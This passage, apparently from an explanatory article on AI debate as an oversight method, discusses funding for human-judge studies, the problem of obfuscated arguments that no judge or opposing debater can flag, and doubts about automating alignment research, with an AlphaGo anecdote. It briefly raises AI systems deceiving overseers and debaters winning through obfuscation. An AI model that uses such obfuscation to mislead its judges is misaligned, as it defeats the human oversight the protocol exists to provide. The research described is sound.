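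Human studies have smaller and less specific sources of help. In 2025, Irving invited academics and nonprofits to apply to UK AISI for grants of up to £200,000, and the institute's agenda included a call for cognitive scientists and people who could run human experiments. In its launch post, Resolution lists experiments on debate among its plans but doesn't specify whether the judges will be people. Irving's argument about proofs doesn't apply to human studies, because no program can check whether a tired or biased person would accept an obfuscated argument. These studies need someone to recruit good judges and give them time.

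Researchers also disagree about how far to trust AI-run research on these problems. Irving and Pfau helped write *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, and Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Irving explained to 80,000 Hours why he worries more about alignment than about making models more capable. During the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a person. The developers noticed the weakness and fixed it. Developers of a debate protocol that rewards obfuscation may get no such warning, because neither the judge nor the opposing debater can point to anything wrong.
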